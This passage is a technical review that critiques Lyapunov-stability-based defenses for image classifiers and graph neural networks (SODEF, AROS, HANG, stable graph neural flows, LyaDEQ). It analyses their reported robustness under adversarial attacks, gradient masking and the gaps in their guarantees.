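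An attack on the extractor alone could distinguish between the two. It would perturb an outlier until its features resemble those of a familiar image, then pass the result to AROS. The main experiments include no such attack. AutoAttack partly guards against masking because it includes Square, but when used on SODEF it failed on many images where the APGD transfer attack later succeeded.

AROS relies on the same local theory as SODEF, so its guarantee applies only to small shifts in the features and gives no radius in pixels. The guarantee is even weaker for real outliers, because training places equilibria only near familiar features and synthetic outlier features.

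### The Hamiltonian critique

Graph networks often classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and those of its neighbors. A graph neural flow uses a differential equation to describe how the features of all nodes change as neighbors exchange information. Attackers can inject nodes or alter edges. Because the edges are part of the equation, these attacks change the equation itself, as attacks do in LyaNet.

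Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that Lyapunov stability alone does not make such a classifier robust. Three of them had helped to design SODEF. Their objection is that an equation with a single attracting equilibrium draws the nodes of every class to the same point. Their example is

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −5y.

Suppose a node of class 1 starts at (0, 1), an attacker shifts it to (0.05, 1), and the final layer assigns class 1 if y > x. The attacked node starts on the correct side of this boundary but is on the wrong side from t ≈ 0.75 onward. By t = 1 the perturbation has shrunk by 63%, as expected of a stable system, but the y coordinate, which identifies the class, has shrunk by 99%.

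Zhao and colleagues state that every linear classifier eventually fails here. This is too strong, because a classifier that uses only the sign of y stays correct. Their main point still holds, because stability does not make training choose that classifier. The point applies when classes share an equilibrium, and they note that SODEF needs its special final layer to keep the classes' equilibria apart.

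As an alternative, they propose HANG, which borrows its equation from Hamiltonian mechanics. Each node has a position q and a momentum p, and a network learns an energy H(q, p). The features follow

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q,

which keeps H constant along every trajectory. The features therefore can't all settle at one attracting point.

A perturbation can grow even when energy is conserved. If the energy is H = qp, then q grows like e^t while p shrinks like e^(−t), so the energy stays constant but a perturbation of q is 148 times as large by t = 5. A variant, HANG-quad, uses an energy designed to have many local minima, which makes the equilibria at those minima Lyapunov-stable in the textbook sense, but without friction, perturbations around them don't die out.

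On Cora, a citation network, Zhao and colleagues injected nodes whose features they had optimized with PGD on a surrogate model. HANG kept 78.4% accuracy and HANG-quad 79.1%, while the other six networks kept between 35% and 43%. Those six included GRAND, a flow based on heat diffusion with proven Lyapunov stability under certain conditions, and GraphCON, which conserves energy under certain conditions. GraphCON did much worse than HANG, so energy conservation may not be what protects HANG.

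On a network of political blogs with a quarter of the edges altered before training, HANG's accuracy was 65.8%, slightly below GRAND's, while HANG-quad's was 86.9%. Stability may explain the difference between the two variants, but they also use different networks for the energy. These main tests used attacks generated with a surrogate model rather than attacks designed for HANG, and the theory provides no limit on how many injected nodes or altered edges can be tolerated.

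### Lyapunov-stable graph flows

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Stable Graph Neural Flow*, return to Lyapunov stability and build it into the equation. Zhao and Kang are among the authors of this paper too. For a base flow F, a learned function V and a rate c > 0, the new right-hand side is F wherever ∇V · F ≤ −cV, and otherwise

F − ∇V (∇V · F + cV) / ‖∇V‖².

The correction makes V fall at exactly the rate cV wherever F alone would be too slow. Unlike LyaNet's penalty, this works for any weights. V has the same form as in Zubov-Net, but with its single minimum fixed at zero:

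V(u) = σ(g(u) − g(0)) + ‖u‖²,

Since σ is never negative, ‖u‖² ≤ V(u), and it follows that

‖u(t)‖² ≤ V(u(0)) e^(−ct).

All features therefore shrink to zero, whatever the node's class, which is the shared equilibrium Zhao and colleagues had warned about. The bound also holds for an attacked graph, but it implies only that the attacked features also shrink to zero. Chu and colleagues call this certified robustness, although it gives neither an input radius nor a guarantee about the label. Classification has to rely on the differences between features that remain at a finite time.

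A second version uses a fractional derivative, which depends on the whole history of the features instead of only their current rate of change. Its order β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 1 gives the ordinary derivative. When β is below 1, the guaranteed decay of V is slower than exponential. With β = ½ and a rate constant of 1, the bound on V is still 17% of its initial value at t = 10, compared with 0.005% for the ordinary equation.

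The table shows accuracies with GRAND as the base flow. PGD and TDGIA both inject nodes, and TDGIA also looks for weak points in the graph where it can attach them. Pubmed is a larger citation network.

| Test | GRAND | Stable | Stable, fractional | HANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, black-box PGD | 36.8% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| Cora, white-box PGD | 36.0% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| Cora, white-box TDGIA | 14.7% | 58.6% | 56.7% | 64.5% |
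| Pubmed, black-box PGD | 44.6% | 63.0% | 61.7% | 81.8% |
| Cora, 25% of edges altered | 55.3% | 76.0% | 76.7% | – |
| Pubmed, 25% of edges altered | 83.7% | 68.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

White-box PGD lowers the accuracy of the stable flows more than black-box PGD does, as expected if the gradients are informative. Accuracy also falls steadily as the attack budget grows. The fractional flow drops from 80.8% with 60 injected nodes to 52.0% with 200.

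On Citeseer, another citation network, the stable version of a flow called GraphBel was more accurate under white-box TDGIA (75.4%) than under black-box TDGIA (71.7%) or on the clean graph (74.6%). This suggests that the white-box attack failed, as in SODEF's tests.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with stability as the explanation. The projection that helps on Cora lowers the score on Pubmed by 15 points when the attacker alters edges before training. The theorem doesn't usefully cover this case, because the altered graph changes the learned weights as well as the features.

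Chu and colleagues add a final layer meant to separate the classes' equilibria, but their equation has only one equilibrium. Replacing this layer with an ordinary one usually lowered accuracy by a few points, but in one case, a stable GraphCON under TDGIA on Cora, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.6%. This ablation keeps the projection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stability. Training the same extra layers without the projection would isolate that effect.

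The white-box tests use general attacks, not ones designed around the projection. A simple adapted attack would be to optimize the injected nodes on the base flow and then test them on the stable one. This is possible because Chu and colleagues train the base flow first and add the stability module afterward.

### LyaDEQ: stability around a fixed point

The projection had already appeared in LyaDEQ, by Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*. A deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with one function f and outputs a state z* that satisfies

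z* = f(z*, x),

where x is the image or its extracted features. LyaDEQ treats F(z) = f(z, x) − z as the right-hand side of a differential equation and applies the projection to it. An orthogonal layer then spreads the results for different classes apart.

The published equations don't stabilize these fixed points. F is zero at z* by definition, so ∇V · F is also zero, which is greater than −cV unless z* is the origin. The projection therefore changes F at z*, so z* is no longer an equilibrium. The only remaining equilibrium is the origin, which is the same for every image. With the simplest choice, V = ‖z‖², the module's output at z* is −(c/2)z*, which scales all features by the same factor and can be undone by the next layer. With a learned V, the module is just another layer applied to z*.

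Even a correct stability proof would only cover changes to the solver's starting state, which is the same for every image. An attack moves the fixed point instead, as it can in LyaNet.

Chu and colleagues tested LyaDEQ only against PGD and I-FGSM, a similar gradient attack. They used two steps at a budget of 2/255 and ten steps at 8/255. The table gives accuracies under PGD. IBP-MonDEQ is an equilibrium model that allows provable bounds on its outputs.

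| Model | MNIST, 2/255 | MNIST, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium model | 46.0% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 11.1% |
| LyaDEQ | 50.7% | 50.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| LyaDEQ without orthogonal layer | 23.2% | 23.2% | 47.1% | 46.1% |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 94.9% | 94.6% | 27.6% | 23.6% |

LyaDEQ classifies 87.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy drops 43 points at an attack budget of 2/255, but only one more point when the budget quadruples to 8/255. Chu and colleagues interpret this as insensitivity to the size of the attack, but it is more likely that the attack gets stuck, because robust accuracy normally keeps falling as the budget grows. At 2/255, LyaDEQ is also less accurate than an ordinary 56-layer residual network, which scores 52.7%.

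LyaDEQ combined with TRADES reached 72.4% accuracy at 8/255 under I-FGSM and 48.3% under PGD. In this experiment, the two attacks used the same step size and number of steps, but PGD added a random start. The I-FGSM result therefore overstates robustness by at least 24 points. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) points out that earlier tests of equilibrium models used inexact gradients, which may also have masked the models' weaknesses.

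The ablations don't show a consistent benefit from the orthogonal layer. It raises accuracy by 27 points on MNIST but lowers it by two on CIFAR-10 under PGD. On MNIST, adding the stability module without this layer halves the ordinary model's accuracy. None of the tests includes AutoAttack, a transfer attack or an attack adapted to LyaDEQ.

For equilibrium models, other methods provide guarantees about the input. IBP-MonDEQ bounds the output over a range of images, and *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses network structures with controlled Lipschitz constants. Both approaches limit how much the output can change when the image changes, which LyaDEQ's stability condition does not do.
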